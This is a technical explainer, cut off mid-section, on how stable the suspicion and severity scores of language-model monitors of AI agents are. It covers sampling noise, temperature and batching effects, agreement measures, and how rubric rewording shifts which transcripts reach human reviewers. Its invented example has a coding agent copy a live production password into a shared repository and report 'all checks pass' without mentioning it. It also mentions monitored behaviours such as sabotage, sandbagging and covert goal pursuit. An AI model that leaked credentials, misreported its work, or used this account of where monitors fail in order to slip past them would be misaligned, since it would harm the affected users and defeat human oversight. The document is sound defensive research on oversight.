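# Run-to-run variance and prompt sensitivity of LLM monitor suspicion scores

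## How a monitor scores a transcript and when a score is escalated

A language-model monitor is a language model that a developer prompts to read the record of an AI agent's work and score how suspicious or harmful the work looks. A person reviews records that score above a set threshold, such as 7 or higher. The same model can give the same record a 7 on one reading and a 6 on the next, so whether the record is reviewed can change from run to run. A small edit to the monitor's instructions can also raise or lower many scores together.

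A trajectory is the record of one agent run, with its messages, its tool calls (the commands the agent sends to other software) and their outputs. A transcript is the trajectory written out as text. The rubric is the part of the monitor's prompt that defines a violation and the meaning of each score. A judge is any language model that grades text against an instruction, so a monitor is one kind of judge. Researchers have studied the stability of judges that grade chatbot answers far more than the stability of monitors, and findings about chatbot judges may not hold for monitors.

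### Offline monitoring in 2026

Most monitoring is done offline, after the agents have acted. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes the usual arrangement, in which monitors go through transcripts of agents' actions and flag the suspicious ones, then human reviewers judge whether the activity is concerning and decide what to do about it. The companies worry that a misaligned agent, one with aims its developers did not intend, could use its access to sabotage safety research or model training. GovAI knew of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had published anything about their offline monitoring.

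The trade news site IT Brief UK reported that in March 2026 OpenAI disclosed a monitor built on its GPT-5.4 Thinking model. The monitor reviewed internal coding agents' sessions within 30 minutes of their end and gave each session a category and a severity level. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment with tools. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the current internal system, which has several layers. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, lightweight classifiers first screen the model's internal activity, a reviewer model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent examines whatever the reviewer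 flags. For sensitive workloads, a further automated check compares the conversation with network logs. High-priority security alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes.

Apollo Research, a safety organisation outside the large developers, offers Watcher, a monitoring product for AI agents. Apollo's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) includes a simpler version of the same layering, in which a fast general monitor runs first and a stronger or more specialised one checks what the first one flags.

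### One case through the pipeline

In an invented example, an engineer asks a coding agent to repair a deployment script that fails at the login step. The agent finds that the script lacks a database password. It searches the engineer's machine, finds a live production password in another project's settings file, pastes it into the script and commits the script to a private repository that forty colleagues can read. It then reports "Fixed the login step, all checks pass" without mentioning the password.

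The monitor receives this trajectory together with a prompt. Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) prints an example for mishandled credentials, from a family of prompts that run to about 281 lines each. It first assigns the model a role and defines the failure. The model must then describe the context, separate what the agent did from what the user pasted in, and go through the transcript message by message, quoting every credential and noting who put it there, where it ended up and whether it looks real. The prompt also includes a rubric that scores severity from 1 to 10 by "blast radius", meaning how many people could get at the exposed secret, and a fully worked example.

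For the deployment script, the monitor's written reasoning might cite three grounds for suspicion: the password is real and belongs to a production system, the agent copied it without permission, and it gave no warning. As mitigating factors, it might list that the repository is private and that the company can change the password. The model ends its answer with a score of 7. Ordinary code reads that number and compares it with the escalation threshold, the score at or above which a trajectory goes for review. The threshold here is 7, so the case goes to a reviewer, but a score of 6 would not have been escalated.

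Extracting the score from a monitor's output can also introduce errors. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, had monitors write out their reasoning and then a score from 1 to 10, and entered a 5 whenever the model refused or gave no valid score. That default is reasonable for an experiment, but in a deployment with an escalation threshold of 7, no refusal would be escalated. The same paper defines a monitor as a model and a prompt together. This definition is useful because changing either one produces a different monitor, even if the dashboard still shows the old name.

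The 7 is also partly random. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the sampler favors likely tokens. If the model's raw score for token $i$ is $z_i$, the sampler uses probabilities proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$, where $T$ is the temperature. At $T=1$ the sampler uses the model's own probabilities. Suppose that at the final position these are 55% for "7", 30% for "6" and 15% for "8". Lowering $T$ to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales, giving about 73%, 22% and 5%. As $T$ approaches zero, the sampler almost always picks the most likely token.

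The hundreds of tokens of reasoning before the final digit are also sampled, though, so a monitor whose first sentence happens to focus on the private repository may reach a different score from one that starts with the word "production". Storf and colleagues ran all their monitors at a temperature of 1.

### What the number stands for

The 7 in the deployment case is a severity score, which grades how harmful the behaviour was. Many monitors instead return a suspicion score, which grades how likely it is that the agent misbehaved at all. The two scores can easily differ. An agent that openly deletes an unneeded temporary file against instructions has certainly broken a rule but done almost no harm. Faint signs that an agent is copying its own weights to an outside server would deserve a low suspicion score and a very high severity score. In the deployment case, the password is certainly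 in the repository, but the closing message leaves room for doubt about whether the agent deliberately hid this from the engineer. A fair suspicion score for deliberate concealment might be 5.

Research prompts use both kinds of scale, often with the same range. The judge prompt in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a study of agents under pressure to reveal a protected value, uses a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 means that the agent is "very likely breaking the operator rule". That scale doesn't distinguish a small breach from a ruinous one. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, the monitor gives a probability between 0 and 1 that a transcript should be flagged. Storf and colleagues asked for a degree of suspicion, which is looser than a probability. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for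 Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) used severity, from "no issue" to catastrophic and irreversible harm to an organisation. So a 7 from one monitor may measure something different from a 7 from another, even if both monitors are accurate.

A monitor can give a graded score even though the decision to escalate is yes or no. Apollo favors a scale mainly because it lets the people who use a monitor set the threshold to suit their own tolerance for risk, whereas whoever writes a yes-or-no monitor sets the threshold for them. Storf and colleagues used a 1–10 scale because it did significantly better than a binary verdict when false alarms had to stay rare.

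Monitors also differ in how much of a transcript each score covers. Apollo's monitors, like the one in the deployment case, read a finished trajectory and score it once. Others score while the agent is still working. The reviewer model in OpenAI's system checks internal coding traffic at the end of each turn, and Anthropic's auto mode for its coding agent Claude Code decides whether the agent's next action may go ahead. A step-by-step monitor might give the deployment agent a 4 when it opens the other project's settings file and a 7 when it commits the password. If the agent noticed its mistake a minute later, removed the password and told the engineer to change it, a monitor of the whole trajectory could take into account this correction, which would come too late to affect the step score issued at the commit.

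The choice of unit also affects the false alarm rate. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, a harmless run of 40 steps will set off at least one alarm about a third of the time, since $1-0.99^{40}\approx 0.33$. Errors within a run tend to be related, so the true figure would probably be lower, but it would not be 1%. Using the highest step score as the run's score also tends to select a step whose score was raised by noise. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) accordingly recommends that monitoring systems reject a mismatch between the rows a monitor scores and the units an alarm policy acts on. Its experiments concern activation monitors, which use the agent model's internal states instead of a transcript, but the same counting problem applies to transcript monitors.

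### False alarms and reviewers' time

A threshold's detection rate is the share of bad trajectories that score at or above it, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless trajectories that do. Lowering the threshold from 7 to 6 can raise both rates and never lowers them, so neither means much without the other. METR's monitorability work sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 5% of innocent runs, in which the agent did only its assigned task, and then measures the detection rate.

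METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 agent transcripts. The best prompted monitors tested on it caught 80% to 90% of the runs in which an agent had gamed its task or deliberately underperformed, at a 5% false positive rate. These monitors could see the agent's reasoning where it was available.

When bad runs are rare, a monitor with those rates escalates far more harmless runs than bad ones. Out of 100,000 trajectories, ten of them bad, it sends reviewers eight or nine of the bad ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. In the tests behind Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage*, human annotators spent an average of 103 minutes on each raw transcript. At that pace, 5,000 false alarms would take some 8,600 hours to review. A reviewer who starts from the monitor's explanation will surely be quicker, but even a tenfold saving leaves 860 hours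 of work to find eight or nine cases. Human judgments also can't be treated as ground truth, since those annotators separated sabotage from honest work less well than the best monitor in the test, a 2025 model.

Deployed systems therefore escalate a much smaller share. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's March disclosure covered tens of millions of trajectories and about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts that went to human reviewers, or at most one alert per ten thousand trajectories. A 5% false positive rate on ten million harmless trajectories would have produced half a million alerts. When so few transcripts are escalated, a one-point shift in scores near the threshold can multiply the number sent to reviewers or reduce it to zero.

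To compare monitors without committing to one threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. A perfect monitor gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. But much of that area comes from false positive rates that would overwhelm any review team, so partial AUROC keeps only the part of the curve where the false positive rate is low. Storf and colleagues cut the curve off at a false positive rate of 20% and divide the remaining area by 0.20, which gives the average detection rate over that range. A perfect monitor still gets 1, but random guessing gets 0.1, because its detection rate equals its false positive rate, which averages 10% between 0 and 20%. Monitors they chose by a simple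 search over models and prompts scored 0.853 and 0.866 on 7,500 test trajectories, half of them bad.

Full and partial AUROC can rank monitors differently. In one exploratory run in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, training an activation monitor for the low-false-positive end of the ROC curve lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised its detection rate from 78% to 81% at a threshold meant to allow 10% false positives. A similar attempt aimed at 5% failed badly, so the method isn't reliable, but the first run shows that a monitor with a higher AUROC can still detect less at a given threshold.

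Both areas measure discrimination, meaning how well the scores rank bad trajectories above harmless ones. They don't depend on the scores' absolute level. If every score a monitor gives rose by one point, with none capped at the top of the scale, its AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold of 7 would escalate the trajectories that a threshold of 6 did before.

### What goes into an observed score

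A simple sum keeps the sources of error apart:

observed score = what the trajectory merits + offset of the model + offset of the wording + offset of the ordering + run noise

The score a trajectory merits is the one that careful people with all the facts would give it under the policy the rubric is meant to express. An offset is a systematic shift in the score, which can come from the choice of model, the phrasing of the rubric, the order of its criteria, or whether the rubric comes before or after the trajectory. Run noise is the difference between a single run's score and the average over infinitely many runs under identical conditions. It averages to zero by definition, because any consistent shift counts as an offset.

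Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trajectory in the deployment case merits 6.0, the model's harshness adds 0.8, the rubric's wording adds 0.5 and the ordering subtracts 0.1, for a total of 7.2. On the first run, noise of +0.1 brings the total to 7.3, so the monitor reports 7 and the case goes to a reviewer. On a second run, noise of −0.9 brings the total to 6.3, and the monitor reports 6.

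Rerunning the identical prompt changes only the noise, while the merit and the three offsets stay the same. The average of a hundred runs will settle near 7.2, above the threshold, for a trajectory that should have scored below it. Apollo's calibration study makes the same distinction for severity monitors, where averaging repeated draws from one model cancels its noise but not its bias. Changing an offset requires changing the model, the wording or the order.

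The sum is a simplification. Apollo found that a model may score mild cases too high and serious ones too low. Its offset then depends on the trajectory, so no single correction will remove it. Wording and model can also interact, so a phrase that makes one model stricter may have no effect on another. If an edit to the rubric changes the policy itself, for example by declaring private repositories safe, the merit changes too, and the resulting change in score is not an error.

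Repeated runs measure the size of the noise but not the offsets. Comparing one score before a rewording with one score after it mixes the effect of the new wording with two separate draws of noise, so a drop from 7 to 6 in the deployment case could come from the new rubric or from sampling noise alone. Telling these apart requires first knowing how much the score varies when nothing has changed.

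## How much scores change when the same prompt is run again

A monitor can give the same prompt different scores on different runs for two reasons. The sampler picks tokens at random, and the computers that run the model may round their arithmetic differently from one request to the next. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random picks but leaves the rounding differences.

### How random sampling reaches the score

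Suppose a monitor writes 300 tokens of reasoning before its score, and two runs that have matched so far have a 99% chance of producing the same next token. The chance that all 300 tokens match is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. Most differences are harmless, such as "copied" in place of "pasted". But the model computes each new token from all the text before it, including what it has already written, so an early difference in substance can affect the rest of the reasoning and the score.

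In the deployment-script case, say that 60% of runs open by discussing the production password and 40% by discussing the private repository. Of the runs that open with the password, 85% end in a score of 7 or more, and of the others only 25% do. Overall, $0.6\times0.85+0.4\times0.25=61\%$ of runs escalate the case, and two runs reach different verdicts $2\times0.61\times0.39\approx48\%$ of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

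Removing the randomness from the final digit alone would hardly help here. If every run that opened with the password ended in a 7 and every other run ended in a 6, 60% of runs would escalate the case and two runs would still disagree 48% of the time. The probability that the model assigns to "7" at the last position is also a poor guide to run-to-run variance, because it describes only the spread that remains after one particular piece of reasoning. A monitor can assign 99% probability to a 7 after one piece of reasoning and 99% to a 6 after another.

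### Why temperature 0 may not give the same score twice

The same prompt can produce different text even at temperature 0, where the sampler always takes the most likely token. Computers round to a limited number of digits after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. On a machine that kept three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 would round to 1,000, and adding another 4 would change nothing. Adding the two 4s first would give 8, and 1,000 + 8 would round to 1,010. Real hardware rounds far more finely, but a language model computes each token's raw score from sums with thousands of terms.

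Companies that serve models process many users' requests together in batches, and the software often groups its additions differently depending on the batch size. Rounding may therefore differ slightly between runs of the same transcript, depending on how busy the service is. This usually has no effect, because the top token leads by a wide margin. But when two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can swap them, and the two runs then continue from different text.

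Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) write in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* that results can still vary between runs at temperature 0 because of numerical effects and changing batches. They cite a report that one security scanner changed its verdict on 14% of items over five runs at temperature 0.

Batch-invariant serving removes the dependence on batches by adding up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With the same model, software and hardware, a prompt at temperature 0 then gives the same output every time, though usually more slowly. This would let an auditor reproduce the score that sent a case to review, but it wouldn't make the score more accurate. A near-tie between two tokens would always resolve the same way when the prompt is identical, but a stray blank line in the transcript could still change the result.

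Users can't always choose temperature 0. OpenAI's early reasoning models, for example, ran at a fixed temperature of 1. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges at temperature 0. They suppressed built-in reasoning in the models that had it, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so their results may not carry over to a monitor that reasons at length. They also turned off response caching, in which software stores an answer and returns it when the same prompt is sent again. With caching on, a repeat test can show perfect agreement because the model ran only once.

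### Measures of repeatability

For numerical scores the simplest measure is the standard deviation per item. A tester scores one trajectory $n$ times and computes

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}{n-1}},$$

where $x_i$ are the scores and $\bar{x}$ is their average. Scores of 7, 6, 7, 7 and 8 have an average of 7 and a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The result is in the units of the scale, so a reader can compare it directly with the distance between a score and the escalation threshold.

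For verdicts, the flip rate is the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If a monitor escalates a case in a share $p$ of its runs, the flip rate is $2p(1-p)$. Published studies use this term or similar ones for other quantities, and the differences are large. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines "flip rate" as the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict. Yang and colleagues count an item as changed if any of three runs differs from the others. The table compares the three measures for a yes-or-no verdict.

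| Runs that depart from the majority (Yagubyan) | Pairs of runs that disagree (flip rate) | Chance that three runs are not unanimous (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 27% |
| 30% | 42% | 63% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |

Three papers could therefore report instabilities of 10%, 18% and 27% for the same judge, one that departs from its usual verdict in one run out of ten. The figures in the last two columns can be converted into each other exactly. Whenever three yes-or-no verdicts aren't unanimous, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so the flip rate over those three runs is two thirds of the share of items whose verdict changed.

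The intraclass correlation, or ICC, compares the noise with the real differences between items. In its simplest form it is

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between items and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between runs on the same item. An ICC of 1 means that reruns add no noise, and an ICC near 0 means that nearly all the variation is noise. The value depends heavily on which items the tester chose. The same monitor will have a high ICC on a mixture of blatant sabotage and routine work, and a low one on a set of similar borderline cases.

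Krippendorff's alpha, $\alpha=1-D_o/D_e$, compares the observed disagreement, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected if scores were paired at random across items, $D_e$. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On numerical scales, the tester can count a one-point difference as a smaller disagreement than a three-point difference. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, prefer alpha to plain agreement, which can be misleadingly high when one label dominates. In their example, 95% of items get the same label, so two raters who labelled at random in those proportions would agree 90.5% of the time.

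That correction is especially useful for monitors, which escalate very few cases. If a monitor escalates 1% of trajectories on each run, and its verdicts differ between two runs on 1% of all trajectories, its verdicts match 99% of the time. But half of the cases it escalates on the first run are not escalated on the second, and alpha is only about 0.49.

### Repeat tests of judges

Yagubyan tested chatbot judges, not monitors of agents. The judges were two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, and they evaluated two competing answers to each of 29 questions in ten categories. Each judge compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1, choosing one answer or declaring a tie. It also scored every answer separately 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

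In the comparisons, an average of 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the most common verdict. Yagubyan interprets this as about one verdict in seven changing on a rerun, but that understates how often verdicts change. The counts for each question imply that at least 18% of pairs of GPT-4o-mini's runs, more than one in six, gave different verdicts. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict was a tie, with 44% of runs, and the other 56% differed from it. This was possible only because there were three options.

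At temperature 0, the average share of dissenting verdicts fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on seven of the 29 questions, and on one of them its verdicts split evenly. Yagubyan suspects that numerical differences in OpenAI's service caused the remaining variation. But the experiment also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so a judge that tends to pick the first answer could change its verdict even if its arithmetic never varied.

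The temperature-0 test also used only ten trials per question, which makes the improvement look a little larger than it was. When a verdict is equally likely to go either way, the less common verdict makes up about 38% of ten trials on average, and about 44% of fifty.

Scoring each answer separately is closer to what a monitor does, and it avoids order effects from a second answer. These scores had a standard deviation between runs of about 0.60 points at a temperature of 1. The ICC was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, and noise made up 44.7% of the total variance. Noise made up such a large share because Yagubyan had deliberately chosen good answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so their true quality differed little. If the items' true scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, as a mixture of harmless and harmful trajectories might, the same noise would give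 an ICC of about 0.95. The 0.60-point standard deviation is therefore more useful than the ICC for setting a threshold, although it comes from small models and chatbot answers.

Haldar and Hockenmaier found larger inconsistencies in three open-weight models. Each model judged three times whether news summaries were consistent with their articles. Alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On a harder task, choosing the better of two chatbot conversations, Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for 61.3% of items.

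They also warn that turning off sampling lowers accuracy. On the summaries, accuracy without sampling was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points lower for all three models, which is no more than the ordinary spread between single runs. This evidence is too weak to be a reason to avoid temperature 0.

Large recent models have done better at temperature 0, though with exceptions. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026), three models each graded 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam three times at temperature 0, using an official grading regulation and a 0–10 scale with half points. Claude 4.6 Opus was almost perfectly repeatable, with an alpha of 0.998 and an average standard deviation that rounds to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an alpha of 0.945 and an average standard deviation of 0.25 points, and GPT-5.4 Pro had 0.877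 and 0.39 points.

On one answer, GPT-5.4 Pro's three scores had a standard deviation of 1.16, so the highest and lowest were at least two points apart. The team changed the random seed, the number that starts the random generator, between runs. At a true temperature of 0 the seed should have no effect, so the spread must come from numerical differences, some other change in the service, or the service not applying the requested temperature. The experiment can't separate these causes, but it shows that requesting temperature 0 doesn't guarantee a stable score, even from a frontier model.

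### Stable metrics and changing verdicts

In some tests of safety classifiers and monitors, the overall results barely change between runs, which appears to contradict the evidence above. Yang and colleagues studied detectors that decide whether to block agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load to carry out a task. This is closer to monitoring than grading chatbot answers is, although the detector reads a package before use rather than the record of an agent's run.

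The team ran four detectors three times each on seven datasets, using the open-weight model Qwen3.6. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of malicious skills that a detector blocks with the share of its blocks that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The standard deviation of F1 over the three runs was no more than 0.02 in 23 of the 28 combinations of detector and dataset. Verdicts on individual skills were much less stable, particularly on MalWild and MSB-Wild, the two datasets of skills collected from public hubs.

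| Detector | MalWild: F1 (mean ± SD) | MalWild: changed verdicts | MSB-Wild: F1 (mean ± SD) | MSB-Wild: changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | 0.899 ± 0.010 | 16.3% | 0.974 ± 0.003 | 2.4% |
| skill-vetter | 0.888 ± 0.020 | 33.3% | 0.967 ± 0.004 | 10.2% |
| skillspector | 0.654 ± 0.027 | 57.4% | 0.617 ± 0.016 | 42.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 0.729 ± 0.061 | 64.3% | 0.891 ± 0.011 | 31.9% |

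On MalWild, skillspector changed its verdict on 57.4% of skills and AI-Infra-Guard on 64.3%, which correspond to flip rates of about 38% and 43%. F1 also varied more than usual in those two cases, but verdicts can change even when F1 is stable. On MSB-Wild, AI-Infra-Guard's F1 had a standard deviation of only 0.011, yet its verdict changed on almost a third of the skills. On average, roughly 35 of the 167 verdicts would differ between any two runs.

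F1 can stay stable while individual verdicts flip, because flips in opposite directions offset each other. Suppose a detector blocks each of 200 malicious skills half the time. On a typical run it blocks about 100, give or take seven, so its measured detection rate stays near 50%. Yet any two runs will disagree on about 100 of the 200 skills, with roughly as many newly missed as newly caught. The stable total doesn't help a reviewer or someone who installs a missed skill.

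The design of a detector probably matters too. Skill-scanner, the steadiest of the four, sends the model a single prompt and combines its findings with those of fixed rules, which the model can't overrule. Skillspector and AI-Infra-Guard use several model calls, and a later call can dismiss what an earlier one found. Each call is another chance for two runs to diverge. But the number of calls can't be the whole explanation, since skill-vetter also works in many steps and was fairly steady outside MalWild. Yang and colleagues also turned off Qwen3.6's reasoning for AI-Infra-Guard alone, to save time, so its differences from the other detectors may not be due only to design.

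The same cancellation explains why reruns added relatively little error in a study of actual agent monitors. Storf and colleagues ran several monitors three times at a temperature of 1 on two sets of 1,000 synthetic trajectories, half of which showed an agent covertly pursuing its own goal. Each monitor combined a model, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a long or short prompt. On one set, reruns introduced only a small error into partial AUROC compared with the differences between monitors. They also judged the sampling variance to be small compared with the uncertainty from the choice of trajectories.

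This is the right test for choosing the best monitor, which was their purpose, but it reveals little about whether a particular trajectory will cross a threshold of 7 on the next run. Two bad trajectories can swap ranks without changing AUROC, even if one of them drops below the threshold.

On their other set, they also computed log-AUROC, a variant that gives more weight to the lowest false positive rates, and it varied a lot between runs. Flips cancel out less when only the few highest-scoring harmless trajectories determine a metric, because there are fewer flips to offset one another. In a set with 500 harmless trajectories, 100 fall in the region below a 20% false positive rate, but only five fall below 1%. Companies that escalate a tiny fraction of their traffic operate at false positive rates below 1%.

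Run noise can also worsen a metric without making it vary much between runs. Suppose bad trajectories merit 8 on average and harmless ones 5, with a standard deviation of 1 point in each group. If scores are normally distributed and uncapped, the AUROC without run noise would be about 0.98. Independent run noise with a standard deviation of 1 point lowers it to about 0.93. On a large test set, every run will then give an AUROC close to 0.93, because the noise increases the overlap between the two groups' scores by about the same amount each time.

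### Noise gathers on borderline cases

Flips are spread unevenly across questions, which an average flip rate doesn't show. In Yagubyan's test, eight of the 29 questions produced about three quarters of GPT-4o-mini's flips, meaning verdicts that differed from its majority verdict on the same question. On another eight, it gave the same verdict in all 50 trials. The median flip rate per question was only 4%, compared with an average of 13.3%.

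Yagubyan also reports 2.9% dissent on easy questions and 23.6% on hard ones. But the paper defines a hard question as one with a lot of dissent, so this gap can't show that difficulty causes dissent. Judges often changed their verdicts on pairs of answers that they had scored almost the same separately, which is a better clue to the cause.

In Yang and colleagues' datasets, difficulty can be judged separately from how often verdicts flip. All 34 harmless skills in MalWild were labeled malicious until the team reviewed them by hand, so they contain many suspicious-looking patterns. All four detectors changed their verdicts most often on this dataset. For skill-vetter, the share that changed was 33.3% on MalWild and between 2.5% and 11% on the other six. Difficulty had a much smaller effect in the same direction on judges of chatbot answers at temperature 0. Across 16 of the judges in Norman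 and colleagues' study, average agreement between reruns fell from 0.943 on a common benchmark to 0.911 on a harder one.

Part of the reason is that half a point of noise can move a score across a threshold only if the score was already close to it. The noise may also be larger when a case can be read two ways, as the deployment script can, because the monitor can generate arguments for one reading in one run and for the other in the next. A trajectory in which the agent only fixes a typo leaves little room for different readings.

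Which cases are borderline also depends on the judge model. On one writing question, 44% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts differed from its majority verdict, while GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict 50 times. On one ethics question, GPT-4o-mini always gave the same verdict, while 38% of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts differed from its majority verdict. A team that finds the unstable cases for one monitor therefore can't assume that the same cases will be unstable after it changes the model.

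Because of this unevenness, a low average flip rate can be misleading. Suppose 95% of a company's trajectories are routine and never flip, and two runs disagree on 40% of the rest. The overall flip rate is only 2%, but nearly all the cases that reviewers might see are in the unstable 5%.

### Stability and model strength

The best evidence on monitors of agents comes from Apollo Research's calibration study, in which 16 models scored the severity of failures in 2,904 coding-agent trajectories. Larger and newer models varied less when they scored the same trajectory again, and better-performing models also tended to vary less. A cheaper model that screens all traffic is therefore likely to give noisier scores than a frontier model.

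Haldar and Hockenmaier likewise report that newer and larger judges were more consistent. Their results support only the claim about newer judges, because the most consistent model, Qwen 3, has 32 billion parameters and the least consistent, Llama 3.1, has 70 billion.

High repeatability doesn't show that a judge is good, since a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. The most repeatable judge in Norman and colleagues' study was the small Qwen 3 8B, with an agreement between reruns of 0.992. It also had the strongest bias towards one position in the pair and among the lowest agreement with the correct answers on the harder benchmark.

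A model's repeatability on one task is weak evidence of its repeatability as a monitor, where the prompt is different, the answer is longer and the temperature may differ too. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Flash chose between two answers at temperature 0, its agreement between reruns was 0.988 on the common benchmark. But in Apollo's study, where judges wrote a detailed rationale and then a severity score, it was among the smaller models that gained most from repeated scoring, which suggests that its individual scores were noisy.

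## How much the wording of the rubric changes scores and verdicts

To separate the effect of a new rubric wording from run-to-run noise, a team needs to measure two flip rates over many trajectories. The first is how often verdicts differ between the old wording and the new, and the second is how often they differ between two runs of the same wording. The excess flip rate is the first rate minus the second.

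Suppose a monitor reads 500 trajectories. Its verdict changes on 45 of them (9%) when the team switches to the new wording, and on 35 (7%) when the team runs the old wording again. The excess flip rate is the difference, 2 percentage points. Reporting only the 9% would overstate the effect of the new wording, since most of those changes can be explained by run-to-run noise.

### Why a noisy monitor can look insensitive to wording

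Say a monitor escalates a trajectory in a share $p$ of its runs under the old wording and a share $q$ under the new one. One run under each wording will disagree with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. Two runs under the old wording disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two under the new wording with probability $2q(1-q)$. Subtracting the average of these two rerun rates gives

$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big]=(p-q)^2.$$

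So for each trajectory, the excess flip rate is the square of the change in escalation probability, which makes moderate shifts look small. In the invented deployment-script case, the monitor escalated in 61% of runs. If a new wording raises that to 81%, the two wordings disagree 43.2% of the time, while reruns of the same wording disagree 39.2% of the time on average. The excess is only 4 percentage points, although the chance that the case reaches a reviewer has risen by 20.

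The team could do fewer runs by repeating only the old wording. Two runs of the old wording disagree 47.6% of the time, so the excess would be −4.4%. The new wording made the monitor's verdicts on this case more consistent, and a team that didn't know this might read the negative number as proof that the wording has no effect.

If a monitor never varies between reruns, and a new wording changes 4% of its verdicts from "ignore" to "escalate", its excess flip rate is also 4%, and it escalates 40 more trajectories per 1,000. A noisy monitor whose escalation probability rose by 20 percentage points on every trajectory would have the same excess flip rate but would escalate 200 more per 1,000.

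Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, derive the same relation for any number of answer options, and their data illustrate the problem. They asked judges to rate the coherence of news summaries from 1 to 5, using two wordings of the instruction and running each wording twice. Llama 3 8B gave the same rating on every rerun but on only 66.8% of summaries after the rewording, a loss of 33.2 points. One of their two DeepSeek V4 Flash set-ups gave the same rating on 63.0% of reruns and 62.8% of rewordings, a loss of 0.2 points. DeepSeek's ratings stayed the same after a rewording slightly less often than Llama's did, although the 0.2-point loss makes DeepSeek look almost unaffected by wording.

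They therefore do not interpret any result where the judge's agreement between reruns is below 90%, which rules out 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task. They chose this cut-off after a pilot in which a wrong sampling setting lowered agreement between reruns to 86.4% and hid the whole wording effect. The rule introduces its own bias because it keeps the judges whose agreement has the most room to fall. Without it, the average loss of agreement on coherence would be 15.8 points instead of 18.1, and the averages for the other three tasks would change by half a point or less.

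The software around the model matters for the same reason. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that sent it items in batches of fifty, its agreement between reruns on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The corrected loss from rewording also fell, from 20.6 points to 12.4, which made the judge look better even though it had become less consistent across both reruns and rewordings. A wording test on bare model calls is therefore weak evidence of how a monitor will behave inside a larger pipeline.

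### Equivalent rewrites of a safety policy

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on monitors of agents. It tested five judges that read an agent's trajectory and a written safety policy, then return "safe" or "unsafe". They are monitors in the sense used here, though they give no graded score. The trajectories came from ASSEBench and R-Judge, two public collections of agent runs with human safety labels. Four of the judges were small, cheap models of the kind companies might use to screen traffic, and the fifth was a larger model, GPT-5.6-sol.

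Another model rewrote the policy in several ways. Three kinds of rewrite were meant to leave its content alone:

- changing the syntax, for example from active to passive voice
- swapping in synonyms of equal force, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not"
- moving the exceptions from the clauses they qualify into a section at the front

Deciding whether two policies mean the same thing takes judgment, and Weng and colleagues checked this more carefully than most. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points: how strongly the policy forbids something, what it covers, which exceptions it allows, who bears the burden of proof, what the judge should decide by default, and how much risk counts as a violation. A rewrite passed only if all three annotators found all six unchanged. On the first attempt, 97% passed, and the team regenerated the rest until they passed.

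Each judge ran at temperature 0, three times with the original policy and once with each rewrite. The table gives the excess flip rate for each kind of equivalent rewrite. The last column gives the share of verdicts that changed when a deliberately lenient policy replaced a strict one. Noise is not subtracted from this share.

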